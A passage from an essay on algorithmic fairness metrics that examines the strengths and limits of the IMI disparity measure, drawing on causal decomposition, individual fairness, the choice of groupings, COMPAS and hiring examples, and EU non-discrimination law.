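Calculating IMI requires only the joint probabilities of group, label and prediction. Calculating a path-specific effect usually also requires a causal graph, and sometimes the exact functions that link the variables. In the CV example, the degree may affect the score even if reviewers give men with either degree the same score, because an unrecorded factor that influences both the choice of degree and the score could cancel the effect.

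Plecko and Bareinboim's split into direct, indirect and spurious effects is easier to calculate. It treats all the mediators, the variables that the attribute may influence, as one group, and it needs only ordinary data if its assumption about confounding holds. The auditor needs one model of the expected outcome and another of the probability of belonging to each group.

Counting all the mediators as a single indirect route can hide a penalty that the model adds through one of them. In the version with coding experience, the indirect effect is 2 points for the reviewers, all through coding, and 0.72 points for the model, all through the degree. The analysis would show a smaller indirect effect and miss the new penalty through the degree. Plecko and Bareinboim found that race had a smaller indirect effect on the COMPAS score than on actual reoffending, and saw no concerning violation there,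 but the effect through one of the combined routes could still be larger for the score.

### Individuals and the choice of groups

IMI describes groups, not individuals. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a criterion for individuals in 2012. It requires that the difference between two people's predictions be no larger than the difference between the people themselves, so that similar people receive similar predictions.

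Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, objects that this criterion needs a measure of how similar two people are. If a second algorithm learns which characteristics matter, someone has to check that algorithm for fairness too. Several equally accurate algorithms may also disagree about who is similar to whom. Eva concludes that group criteria, used together, are at least as good at detecting bias. This is a reason to keep group measures, but it does not make any single one informative about individuals.

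Plecko and Bareinboim offer a partial remedy by calculating how much each person's record contributes to an estimated effect. In the COMPAS data, a small minority of people accounted for the direct effect of race, so investigators could start with those cases.

A separate difficulty is that IMI depends on how the analyst groups people. Suppose half of a population belongs to group A, and groups B and C make up a quarter each. The pass rates in the labels are 50, 60 and 40 per cent for A, B and C, and a model predicts passes for 50, 70 and 30 per cent. With three groups, IMI is 0.045 bits. If the analyst merges B and C, the merged group has a pass rate of 50 per cent in both labels and predictions, like group A, and IMI is zero. Such merging is common. For example, Plecko and Bareinboim divide the people in the COMPAS data into white and non-white.

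Using every possible group doesn't solve the problem, because everyone belongs to a great many groups. The philosopher Lily Hu makes this point about calibration. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* summarises her argument, a score may be calibrated for men and women, or for black and white people, but only a perfectly accurate score is calibrated for every group people belong to. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), Hu extends the objection to criteria that compare average scores with actual rates. She argues that these criteria either face the same problem or concern only groups, in which case she thinks they have much less moral weight.

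Some philosophers also question whether sex can be separated from the characteristics that go with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann that being steered towards maths may be part of what it is to be a man in a given society. If so, it makes little sense to change an applicant's degree while holding their sex fixed, and the split between direct and indirect effects loses its meaning. Naftali Weinberger replies that causal analysis can study the signals of sex or race instead. IMI does not require the split, but it relies on the categories recorded in the data.

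### IMI as a diagnostic

One reply to all these objections is that the measure was never meant to settle whether a model is unfair. Yeom and Tschantz treat their tests as diagnostics that can provide evidence against a model but cannot show that it is fair. They do not offer an algorithm for removing disparity amplification, because they think that would treat the symptom rather than the cause. When a model fails a test, someone should investigate whether the learning algorithm, the labels or the features are at fault. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, likewise holds that fairness metrics are at best diagnostics and should never serve as constraints. That view is also a reason not to use the training penalties described earlier as targets.

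The reply works reasonably well for biased labels. A clearly positive IMI is a reason to examine the inputs, the loss and the cut-off. An IMI near zero with a large legacy is a reason to examine how people produced the labels. The auditor still needs outside evidence, such as a survey of drug use, to decide whether the labels are wrong.

IMI works badly as a diagnostic for causal routes. In the CV example it is strongly negative, so an auditor who investigated only positive values would miss the model's penalty on statistics degrees. A simple additional check would be to compare people of the same sex who have different degrees. The reviewers score them equally, but the model's scores differ by 1.2 points.

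Much of the objection holds for groups and individuals. An auditor can repeat the calculation for several groupings if the sample is large enough, but someone still has to choose the groupings.

Narayanan also worries that measuring disparities draws attention away from larger questions. Many hiring tools have passed bias audits, but he knows of no vendor that has allowed an independent audit of whether its tool predicts job performance. One video-interview tool gave the same candidate a much higher score after journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background. If bookshelves were equally common behind men and women, that flaw would not affect IMI for sex. Narayanan asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. People who object to jailing defendants for crimes they might commit would still say no. Hertweck and Räz make a similar point about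 bail, and say that better values on their metrics do not mean that anyone has achieved fairness, even incrementally. Narayanan acknowledges, however, that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay larger reforms.

### Is a reproduced disparity acceptable?

Even people who agree that the labels are accurate and the model has added nothing can disagree about whether the remaining disparity is fair.

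Eva defends a criterion called base rate tracking, under which the gap between groups in average scores should equal the gap in how often the predicted outcome occurs. The idea is that a difference in treatment needs a proportionate difference in the people treated. With accurate labels, a model that meets this criterion has an ITV of zero. Eva thinks predicting too small a gap can be as unfair as predicting too large a gap. If women reoffend much less often than men, a model that gives both sexes similar risk scores is unfair to women. A negative IMI could therefore be a sign of harm.

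Eva's defence leaves open whether to compare differences or ratios, and the two can give opposite results. The lenient screening model described earlier, for example, widened the difference between men's and women's rates but reduced the ratio.

Others deny that differences in risk always justify differences in treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of airport security, where everyone's bags go through the scanner although some passengers pose less risk. It also describes Seth Lazar and Jake Stone's argument that past injustice can give us reasons to care when a model performs worse for a disadvantaged group. On this view, a true difference between groups may be part of the injustice.

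*Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) discusses a related distinction by Sandra Wachter and colleagues between bias-preserving and bias-transforming metrics. Bias-preserving metrics take the status quo in the training data as a starting point and require equal error rates. Bias-transforming metrics require equal decision rates, so anyone who wants to keep a disparity must openly decide to. Wachter and colleagues prefer bias-transforming metrics for pursuing the aims of European non-discrimination law. *Privilege Scores* (2025) explains that bias-preserving metrics assume a world without discrimination and are meant only to avoid making society more unequal. An IMI of zero is a bias-preserving criterion, since a perfect copy of the labels always achieves it.

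EU law does not distinguish between introduced and reproduced disparities either. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) explains that indirect discrimination in EU law occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. A disparity that a model copies from its labels can meet that definition, and one that the model adds may fall outside it because it is justified. But the law does not simply favour equal decision rates. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) points out that the law contains no explicit rule that a developer could turn into a metric.

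Whether a difference is unfair also depends on how the prediction is used. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the argument that COMPAS's higher rate of false positives for black defendants seems unfair when a high score leads to jail, but not when it leads to helpful services. The IMI would be the same in both cases, because the scores and labels would be the same.
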